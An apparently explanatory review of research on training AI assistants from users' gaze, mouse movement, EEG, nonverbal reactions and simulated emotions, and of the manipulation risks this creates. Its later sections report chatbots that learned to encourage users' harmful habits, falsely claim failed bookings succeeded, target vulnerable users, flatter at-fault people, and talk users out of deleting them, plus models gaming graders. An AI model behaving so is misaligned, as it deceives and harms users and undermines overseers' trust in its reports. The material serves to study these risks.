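A reward model that saw only the text picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, which were not trained on these workers' choices, scored 53% and 55%. Chang and colleagues attribute these low scores to the answers rarely containing mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice. The random forest reached 64% with mouse and gaze features.

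That nine-point gain is probably too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features by training on all 695 comparisons, including those later used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without this selection, the forest scored 61%. The comparison also changes both the model and the features, because the text-only model is a neural network and there is no result for a forest trained only on text features. When the researchers added the mouse and gaze features to the neural network instead, its accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. A gain of three to five points seems more realistic.

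The researchers then tested whether better predictions lead to better answers. They trained eight small language models to imitate the collected answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the rejected one less so. The preference models' predictions determined which answer counted as preferred. GPT-4.1 mini rated each model's answers to 300 other questions on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

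| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, neural network | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text, mouse and gaze, neural network | 59% | 0.20 |
| Gaze, random forest | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, random forest | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze, random forest | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | n/a | 0.11 |

The improvement that Chang and colleagues emphasise, from 0.12 to 0.35, therefore comes from mouse data without gaze. Adding gaze made the predictions slightly better but the trained models worse, perhaps because the forest had overfitted to noise in the webcam estimates. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the gap between text and mouse is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although 0.35 is the best result from several variants. Answers from the mouse-trained models were also about 11% shorter than before DPO,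 so the judge didn't prefer them for being longer.

The last row of the table shows the strangest result. Training on the forest's predictions worked three times as well as training on the workers' choices, even though the forest learned about preferences only from those choices. This may be partly because the forest attaches a confidence to each prediction, which let the researchers use a version of DPO that gives clear cases more weight. The workers' choices came without confidences. A forest may also average out careless clicks. But a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the answers, so the improvement was in its ratings, and the workers might not agree with them.

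A small check with human judges is mildly reassuring. They scored one model's answers to 30 questions 0.38 points higher after DPO with the mouse-and-gaze forest, and 0.05 points lower after DPO with the text-only model. But the two judges of each answer agreed only loosely, and the check left out the mouse-only version, which had produced the largest gain.

### Scrolling, filtering and fresh answers

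The page layout and the instructions help explain why mouse movement worked so well. Long answers overflowed their box, so workers had to move the pointer into it to scroll, and the pointer then roughly followed their eyes. They could read short answers without touching the mouse. For those, pointer and gaze were only weakly correlated, and the forest relied more on gaze. The gain after DPO with the mouse-only forest was 0.22 for short answers, 0.39 for medium ones and 0.43 for long ones. The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, which someone using a chatbot at home has no reason to do.

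The sample was small and selective. Of the 83 participants, the researchers flagged 39 for looking too little at the answers or reading too small a share of them, and removed 24 of these after checking their written summaries. This is sensible quality control, but it excludes some of the people who skim, and their behaviour may reveal less about which answers they prefer. Only 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. The researchers seem to have split their test data by comparison and not by worker, so the forest was probably trained on other choices by most of the people it was tested on. It might predict a stranger's choices less accurately, although adding the identities of the most active workers as an input did not improve its predictions.

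Unlike an ordinary reward model, the forest needs a recording of someone reading each answer it scores. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that each new round of training would require recording people again as they read new answers. The researchers envisage a continuous loop of this kind, which a company with many users could run.

In the experiment, mouse movement was evidence about answers that already existed. But an assistant trained month after month on its users' scrolling would partly learn to make people scroll, perhaps by putting the conclusion at the bottom of its answers. There was no sign of this after a single round of training, since the answers became shorter.

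### Attention and approval

Gaze and mouse position mostly track attention, and people pay attention to text they enjoy, distrust or can't follow, so neither signal measures valence. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read pairs of chatbot answers in a laboratory with a dedicated eye tracker. They spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The preference labels came from earlier annotators, however, so some of the readers may have liked the "rejected" answer better. In IFLLM, workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred. The two results are compatible, because IFLLM mainly measures total time and the preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer. If a user lingers over a paragraph, an assistant can't tell from this alone whether she is absorbed or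 confused.

An earlier experiment improved a reward model with gaze data without observing any reader of the answers. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, used software that predicts from a text how long people will look at each word, and fed its predictions to a reward model together with the text. In the best cases, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another. If x is the text and g is the predicted gaze, g depends only on x, so

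P(preference | x, g) = P(preference | x).

The predicted gaze can't contain information about how a particular user felt. It presumably helped by making the text easier to learn from, for instance by marking the words readers tend to dwell on.

The gains from gaze and mouse data are therefore evidence that reading behaviour helps a little in predicting preferences, but they don't show whether feelings do. Reading behaviour helped much less when there was no second answer for comparison, as is the case in most chatbots, which show one answer at a time. When the IFLLM forest had to predict the 1-to-5 score of a single answer, it explained only about 5% of the variation, although the task was harder because workers rarely changed their scores within a session.

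Gaze seems more informative when people choose between pictures. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) predicted with 68% accuracy which of two AI-generated images each of 30 people would choose. Participants' eyes moved towards the chosen image about a second before the decision. They may have partly made up their minds by then, in which case the tracker was partly detecting the choice as it formed.

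### Brain activity during conversation

EEG can come closer to showing whether a person is satisfied with an output, at least under laboratory conditions. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people as they judged AI-generated images satisfactory or not. The best decoder identified the judgement 81% of the time from two seconds of brain activity just before the button press. The researchers had dropped trials in which the person's second rating contradicted the first, which removed many of the hard cases.

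They then built a system that rewrites the prompt and generates a new image whenever the decoder detects dissatisfaction. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But they compared the results only with the first image, so a system that rewrote every prompt several times without EEG might have done about as well.

Conversation is harder to decode. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (January 2026), Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues applied decoders trained on simple exercises to the EEG of people talking with an AI voice agent. All four participants were men, two tested for workload and two for agreement.

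The mental workload decoder learned to distinguish subtraction from rest, with accuracies of 68% and 81% for the two men. Each man then took part in a spelling contest run by the agent, with ten increasingly difficult words, starting with "book". One man's estimated workload rose steadily, and the number of the round accounted for 79% of the variation between rounds. The other man's rose until about the seventh word and then fell, perhaps because he had given up, and his overall trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Because the words got harder over time, tiredness could also explain some of the rise.

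"Agreement" in this study means that something matched the person's expectations. The decoder learned to detect it from recordings of two other men watching a cursor jump towards or away from a target. It was right 67% and 64% of the time, where anything above 56% counted as better than chance. In the conversation, the agent finished sentences with either expected or odd words, such as "mold" for the taste of a soup. The decoder's output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to these words. It did the same on the cursor recordings it had learned from, so the researchers did not statistically test its performance in conversation. Even a working decoder would have detected surprise, and a user may be surprised by an answer she accepts.

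Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, tested agreement in the ordinary sense. Thirteen people read statements on subjects such as immigration and women's rights, one word at a time, and the last word revealed which side the statement took. On data held back from training, the EEG decoder distinguished these morally charged words from neutral ones with 76% accuracy, but agreement from disagreement with only 52%, which is about chance. Some of the 76% may come from the layout, because the charged words always appeared last, after a pause, while the neutral ones came earlier in the sentence. On a separate set of true and false statements, the decoder was 62% accurate. These results suggest that EEG may detect when a remark touches on something important to the reader, but an assistant also needs to know which side she is on to learn her preferences.

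### One rating for a whole conversation

When people rate a conversation as a whole, a system that learns from the rating has to work out how much each remark contributed to it. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to read the transcript and divide the final rating R among the speaker's turns. Each turn t receives a share rₜ, which can be negative, and the model's instructions require that Σₜ rₜ = R. In a second version, the model also reads short descriptions of the listener's nods, smiles, gaze, tone of voice and facial expressions. The researchers trained a text-only reward model on these shares, then used it to train Llama 2 by reinforcement learning.

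The ratings came from pairs of people who talked by video for about half an hour on average, then reported how positive or negative they had felt. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. The language model gave this question a neutral or slightly positive share of the rating when it had only the words. When it also had the listener's reactions, it gave the question a clearly negative share, reflecting awkwardness that a transcript could easily miss.

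Crowd workers then compared the trained chatbots' replies on nine criteria. On conversations like those in the training data, the nonverbal information changed the scores by −2 to +4 percentage points. The share of replies that the workers found interesting rose from 18% to 22%, while the share they thought would make the user feel good fell from 25% to 23%.

The differences were larger on emotional-support conversations. Judges said they would want to talk to the chatbot again in 40% of cases with nonverbal information and 31% without it. But they found that only 77% of its replies made sense with nonverbal information, compared with 83% without it and 92% for the original Llama 2. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of these differences. Nonverbal behaviour seems to have added little in ordinary conversation and perhaps more in emotional support.

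This method uses the listener's reactions as evidence to help locate the remarks that produced the good or bad feeling. But the rating measures how good the person felt, so good feeling is still the training target. The emotional-support replies made less sense after training, which is the kind of side effect one might fear from that target, although it did not occur on conversations that resembled the training data.

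### Choices that might not last

The IFLLM workers chose between answers within minutes of reading them, and the researchers had deliberately picked topics that people would have heard of but not know well. Workers could easily have preferred a confident answer that was wrong. People judged the images in seconds and rated the conversations straight after the call. None of these studies tested whether a method that better predicts such judgements also better predicts what people would endorse later, for instance after checking the facts or acting on the advice.

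Suppose that 80% of choices would survive a second look a week later, and that a model is equally good at predicting the choices that would survive and those that wouldn't. If it predicts the immediate choice with accuracy a, it predicts the later one with accuracy

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a).

An accuracy of 55% becomes 53%, and 64% becomes about 58%, so a nine-point advantage shrinks to a little over five.

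The real figure could be better or worse. People who hesitate are probably more likely to change their minds, and Papadopoulos and colleagues used gaze to tell confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, so gaze might help to pick out the choices worth learning from. But vivid or flattering answers may hold people's attention and disappoint them later, in which case gaze and mouse movements would be especially good at predicting choices that people come to regret. IFLLM contains some data for a first test, since workers reported how much they knew about each topic before and after the conversation, but Chang and colleagues have not yet analysed those answers.

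## Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

Faces, gaze and mouse movements can all help an assistant work out which answers people want. If developers then train the assistant to produce whatever earns a good reaction, it may learn to get that reaction at users' expense. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. Developers train the system to raise a signal, such as a rating or a smile.
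2. Some actions raise the signal without serving the user.
3. The system can find such actions during training.
4. Nothing in training makes those actions costly enough to avoid.

If all four are true, training will make the harmful actions more common, even if nobody planned this.

### Objections to the premises

Training a system to raise a signal doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the signal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably take high-scoring actions without representing the score. A chatbot rewarded when users smile might just become funnier. But the argument that such systems learn to manipulate users only concerns their behaviour, since flattery does users the same harm whether the chatbot does it out of habit or to raise a score.

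The difference matters more in new situations, where a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards can find new ways to earn that reward. Højmark and colleagues tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach some copies of each version that the grader rewards finishing the task, and others that it rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when taught that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when taught that it rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The task was very different from ordinary conversation, but the result suggests that models can become more responsive to what their grader rewards as training continues.

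Users could rate an assistant more highly without being any better off. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, argues that echoing users' beliefs and validating doubtful ideas tends to score well in short-term evaluations. Involuntary feelings look like a safer target because people can't raise their pulse out of politeness, as they can a rating.

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learn as the basic values of much more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one. That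 is a fair answer about pictures, but it doesn't address another of Yudkowsky's objections, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. A drug that made people euphoric would also satisfy the detector, and a more accurate detector wouldn't help because the people would really be happy.

A chat assistant can't give users drugs, but it can change how they feel with words. If it tells the woman from the earlier example that her savings will last until October, when they will actually last until August, her relief, smile and slower pulse will all be genuine. Involuntary signals protect against insincere users, but not against an assistant that changes the feeling itself. They may even remove a safeguard, because a user who suspects flattery can withhold a thumbs-up but may not be able to suppress a smile.

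A system may gradually learn harmful ways to raise the signal, even though training can only reinforce what the system tries. If a chatbot with good safety training never encourages theft, it never earns a reward for doing so. But a slightly more indulgent answer can earn a slightly better rating and become more common, which makes a still more indulgent answer likely in the next round.

Developers can also discourage bad behaviour during training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but judged these predictions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the thumbs-up predictions favoured flattery. The team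 used the predictions only as extra scores when choosing which sampled replies to train on, which limits the pressure to exploit them.

This shows that a developer can notice and respond to the problem. The team became more cautious after its twelfth version lowered one measure of user engagement by 2.9%, even though its reward model had rated that version much better than the previous one. The drop in engagement helped expose that fault, but it would be much less useful for detecting manipulation that kept people chatting.

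### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of short conversations, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the disapproved ones, and the updated chatbot started the next round. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question, so it suits the feedback that real chatbots collect.

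Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The researchers put it in four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users describe a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and want encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to sell medication from her pharmacy was a clever one.
- **Booking.** The reservation tool always fails, but users can't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
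- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users ask questions that reveal their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

Before this training, the chatbot rarely behaved harmfully except in some advice conversations. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. So safety training did not stop the chatbot from finding them, even though KTO explores only by random sampling. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result was not limited to one small model.

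The researchers acknowledge that some of the set-up is unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and rewarded the chatbot for it. In the therapy setting, every user wanted encouragement to relapse, which is also implausible, so the researchers ran it again with a mixture of users. Susceptible users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

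Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A chatbot can learn from ratings to target vulnerable people, even if no one tells it to look for them.

The notes made susceptible users easy to recognise, so the researchers tried other cues, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, because it could not recognise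 them reliably, in 20% of conversations with the others, who never rewarded this behaviour.

The attempted safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training had little effect. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in the booking setting it encouraged the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly, by lying less and talking them out of their plans more. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the changes. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original, perhaps because such tests never include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

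The researchers also gave some trained chatbots a private scratchpad for reasoning before they replied. The chatbots almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so this is weak evidence about motives. But it suggests that checking a chatbot's reasoning for openly malicious plans could miss the problem.

The study used simulated users who gave approval ratings, and it didn't measure how real people felt. It is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeting, but it can't show how often real people would reward harmful advice, or how easily a model could recognise those who would. Recognition seems to matter a great deal. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found targeting when users stated their goals, but a threshold shift when the goals were hidden.

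### Why 2% can be enough

An example with invented numbers shows why training can favour targeting. Suppose candid answers earn an average score of 0.6 from everyone, while manipulative answers earn 0.9 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and 0.3 from the rest.

| Behaviour | Score from the susceptible 2% | Score from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.312 |
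| Be candid with everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Target the susceptible | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.606 |

Targeting susceptible users scores slightly higher than candour, even though manipulating everyone is by far the worst option. Training may therefore not eliminate manipulation. The difference in the overall average is only 0.006, which a developer could overlook or welcome as a small improvement. But the difference is 0.3 within a conversation with a susceptible user, and training uses individual conversations. If a method trained only on the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations, successful manipulation of 2% of users would supply almost a third of the positive examples.

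This assumes that the assistant can recognise susceptible users perfectly. If p is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, manipulation beats candour when

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.6,

which means that p must be above 0.5. Since only 2% of users are susceptible, a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to make manipulation worthwhile. A detector that catches 80% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 1% of the others would still make targeting pay, but one that wrongly flags 2% would not. Emotion sensing could therefore make targeting more profitable if a voice or face reveals who is lonely, worried or eager to please. The low accuracy of current sensors gives some protection, although a user's own words and history may give her away without any sensors.

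With the same numbers, manipulating a susceptible user gains the assistant 0.3, so the expected penalty must be greater than 0.3 to deter it. If reviewers catch one manipulative answer in ten, the penalty for each one they catch must be above 3, which is five times what a candid answer earns. Deleting the answers they catch is weaker than penalising them, because the assistant can still learn from the nine in ten they miss.

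### Smiles that the assistant causes

An assistant that uses reactions as evidence has less reason to manipulate, but it can still go wrong if it acts on what it learns while it is still learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. In the example, becoming a banker is easier. If the child knows that her mother would say banker and her father doctor, she can choose the easier goal by asking her mother, without learning anything from the answer.

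Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the learner's actions can push the expected result in a chosen direction. If a child doesn't know what her parents think, but they agree, she can find out by asking either one. Her choice of parent can't affect the answer, so the process is "uninfluenceable". An assistant could rig its own learning by asking whether the user is satisfied right after a joke instead of after bad news.

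*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that avoids this by trying to satisfy the user's true preferences, which it can't observe directly. It treats whatever the user does as data about those preferences. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the system's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. This can also be a problem, since the system might interrogate people to get information. But it has no reason to make users smile without satisfying their preferences, because it can't learn what they want from a smile it caused that way.

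For example, suppose an assistant proposes a household budget and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the user wants it. She smiles with probability 0.6 if she wants it and 0.2 if she doesn't. When she smiles, the estimate rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

Now suppose the assistant adds a joke that makes her smile with probability 0.9 whether she wants the budget or not. If it takes the joke into account, the estimate after a smile is

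(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The joke may have cheered her up, but it hasn't made the assistant any more confident in the budget.

This safeguard fails if the assistant's model of the user is wrong. Suppose the model doesn't account for the fact that jokes make her smile. The assistant then raises its estimate of the probability that she is satisfied to 0.75 when she smiles and lowers it to 0.33 when she doesn't. If she smiles after 90% of jokes, its average estimate after a joke is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.71, even though the true probability is still 0.5. If developers then train the assistant to produce high estimates of satisfaction, they will reinforce joking because it produces smiles, which the system was designed to treat as evidence of satisfaction.

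It is hard to model how users' reactions relate to their true preferences because nobody can observe those preferences, so designers have to assume a relationship. The EMPATHIC study partly solved this by paying people, but its bus wasn't trying to make anyone smile. A model built from those recordings would have no examples of smiles that the system had produced for their own sake, where accuracy matters most.

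Another approach is to estimate what the user would have said if the assistant had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and to have the assistant aim for that. The assistant then can't gain by influencing her actual reactions. However, it must accurately predict a conversation that never happened, and it might ignore a real correction that she wouldn't have made in the imagined one.

### When the assistant changes what people want

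Even if an assistant models a user accurately, her preferences may change, perhaps partly because of the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because this works better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice could end up completely satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

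Carroll and colleagues use θₜ for a person's state of mind at time t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function. If the assistant takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, it could maximise the total reward as judged at each moment,

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

or as judged by the person's initial state of mind,

Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The choice can completely change what the assistant should do. In another example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He scores its first attempt −100 because he doesn't want to become one, but once he has become one, he scores each further conspiracy theory 100. A system that adds up his scores as they arrive will convert him if it expects at least three rounds. His later approval is sincere, so asking whether he is satisfied won't reveal the problem.

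Sticking to the person's initial preferences would protect Bob if he started out sceptical, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant helps a man fulfil his ambition of becoming a poet, but he then hates being one.

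Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards can help, but not reliably. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to accept Bob's initial −100, but it will show people clickbait, which gets more clicks now and makes them trust its recommendations less later. Looking further ahead takes that loss of trust into account, but also the benefit of converting Bob.

Users' feelings for the assistant could strengthen its influence. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily take advice from those they feel close to. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean making an AI system serve its user's goals while accounting for how the relationship changes both of them. The relationship can change what the user wants and how she perceives and rates the assistant. In reinforcement learning terms, it affects both the reward function and the signal meant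 to measure it.

Kirk and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which an assistant uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, to the detriment of the user's long-term well-being. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but describes a related risk, "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences, so that the assistant appears to be doing exactly what the user wants.

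But an assistant that never influenced anyone would be a poor teacher or therapist. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an assistant might sometimes challenge what a user wants now to help her develop in the long term, for instance by making her do more of a task herself. This could easily become paternalistic, and they favour rational persuasion that the user has asked for. They also ask how people can keep their choices their own while an assistant shapes their preferences, and how they can enjoy its company without neglecting other people. How a user feels in the moment is a poor guide to all of this, as in the hard workout example.

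Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was so cautious that the system could do very little. One of their own proposals lets a system influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This would rule out converting Bob, because his sceptical self objects. It might also rule out helping a smoker to quit, if a possible future self would rather have kept smoking. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because when friends' wishes change, people manage to help them without first settling which wishes should count.

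## Training a chatbot on simulated users' emotions

Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbots with approval ratings from simulated users. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese technology company Tencent, used the simulated user's mood instead. *RLVER*, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards, trained a small language model on conversations with troubled characters. A second language model played each character and reported how the character felt. The method involves no camera, microphone or real person, but it uses an affect signal purely as a training target, so it is a direct way to find out what a chatbot learns from such a target. In November 2026, another team changed what the characters wanted, kept the rest of the training the same, and measured the effect on the chatbot.

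### How the simulated user works

The characters come from SAGE, an earlier Tencent system for testing how well chatbots comfort people. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A language model first invents a persona from a few personality traits, an age and three things the person might say to a friend. It then writes a backstory about a problem, such as how to break up with a partner. Each character also has an intention that it must not reveal. The backstory specifies which kinds of reply fit that intention and will lift the character's mood, and which will lower it.

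After each of the chatbot's replies, the model playing the character analyses the reply's intended meaning, whether it fits the hidden intention and how the character would feel about it. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message to match. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low.

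RLVER turns this test into a training ground. If e_T is the emotion score at the end of the conversation, the reward is

r = e_T / 100,

so a conversation that ends at 70 earns 0.7. The 500 training scenarios have eight hidden intentions between them.

| What the character privately wants | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Help to reflect on the incident and grow | 66 |
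| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| An attentive listener | 63 |
| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that solves the problem | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

It is uncertain how closely the score resembles human feeling. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that it correlates at 0.82 with an established questionnaire about counselling relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, the language model that played the characters by default, also filled in the questionnaire by reading the characters' invented thoughts. The correlation may therefore mostly show that the model is consistent with itself.

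In a more informative check, four annotators read 100 conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and judged whether the character's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85% of the time on average, and with one another 79% of the time. But the annotators had read the character's script. Real people in the character's situation might feel differently, because nobody has written down in advance what will cheer them up.

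Calling the emotion score "verifiable" is also a slight overstatement. Developers who train a model on mathematics can check its answer against the correct one, but there is no correct answer about how a fictional character feels. The score is verifiable only in the sense that the simulator follows set steps and writes out its reasoning for anyone to read.

### What RLVER achieved

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Before training, it left the characters in 100 new scenarios with an average score of 13.3, and 76% of its conversations ended below 10. After training, the best version averaged 79.2, and only 9% ended below 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, averaged 82.4. The trained model lost less than two points on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, and gained about one on programming.

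That version wrote out its thoughts before each reply. A version trained the same way without this step reached 61.7. In both cases, the model's instructed goal was to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, and the instructions didn't cover whether the friend was right.

The test used the same simulator and the same eight hidden intentions as the training. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 therefore shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise, but not whether the model had learned to comfort people well or to say what they wanted to hear. Wang and colleagues also tracked the model's style and found that praise and deep empathy became much more common while advice stayed rare, which fits either explanation.

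The researchers recognised the risk of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend. They argue that a wide range of characters reduces this risk, since a model trained on characters who all want the same thing can exploit that one preference. They also checked that the model wasn't earning higher scores simply by writing longer replies.

The argument about variety holds only if a reply that pleases one character does worse with another. RLVER's standard characters were easy to please. In a separate check on sample replies, their mood rose 52% of the time, and general encouragement could lift it even when the reply missed what they privately wanted. The researchers also tried stricter characters, whose mood rose only 33% of the time, but the best type of model scored 66.4 after training with them, instead of 79.2. RLVER concludes that moderately demanding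 users make better training partners. This is sensible advice for raising the score, but training with easily pleased users gives a model little incentive to learn which users want comfort and which want criticism.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) later tested RLVER's models in 480 conversations with less cooperative simulated users, who did things such as gaslighting the chatbot, escalating, or pressing it for unconditional validation. The best RLVER model was much better at improving users' moods, scoring 0.963 compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. But a separate measure of how well replies tracked the user's emotional state hardly changed (p = 0.650). The researchers caution that these results concern visible behaviour with one family of simulators, not what the model understands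 internally.

### Changing only the mix of users

Zhang and colleagues, a Tsinghua University team with no connection to SAGE's authors, asked what the model learns from the validation-seekers in RLVER's pool. They count 24.6% of the characters as validation-seekers, which matches the 123 of 500 who want either to hear that they are not at fault (66) or to be praised (57).

A model can please such users in two ways. It can target them, endorsing what they did while staying candid with everyone else, or it can become more likely to endorse what anyone did (a threshold shift). To find out which happens, the researchers trained copies of the same Qwen model with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers and kept the other settings the same. They made one run at 12% and three at each of the other shares. Each run had 100 training steps, with 32 characters per step and four conversations per character.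 A newer model, Qwen3.6, played the characters.

They needed a test in which someone else had already decided who was at fault, so they took one from *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The top comment counts as the community's verdict. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The verdict went against the poster, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and blamed the park. Cheng and colleagues found that eight models from 2024 and 2025 sided with at-fault posters 42% of the time on average.

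Zhang and colleagues used 500 posts with a verdict against the poster and 500 with a verdict in the poster's favour. Two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, judged each reply without being told which chatbot had written it. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a warm reply that also pointed out a fault did not count. Two people also labelled 150 of the replies, and where they agreed, the models matched them at least 96% of the time.

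The original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, according to the Qwen judge. The three runs without validation-seekers stayed at 34% to 36%. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in training, the rate rose by 3.1 points according to Qwen and 4.4 according to Gemma. RLVER's default mix of simulated users was enough to produce the effect. The training conversations were in Chinese and the test posts in English, so the model had learned something more general than a few soothing phrases.

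Individual runs varied a good deal. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, the models from the first two runs with 24.6% validation-seekers endorsed them 13 and 6 points more often than the original model did. In the first two runs with 50%, the increases were 11 and 21 points. The trend across ten runs is clear, but the share of validation-seekers doesn't precisely determine any one model's behaviour.

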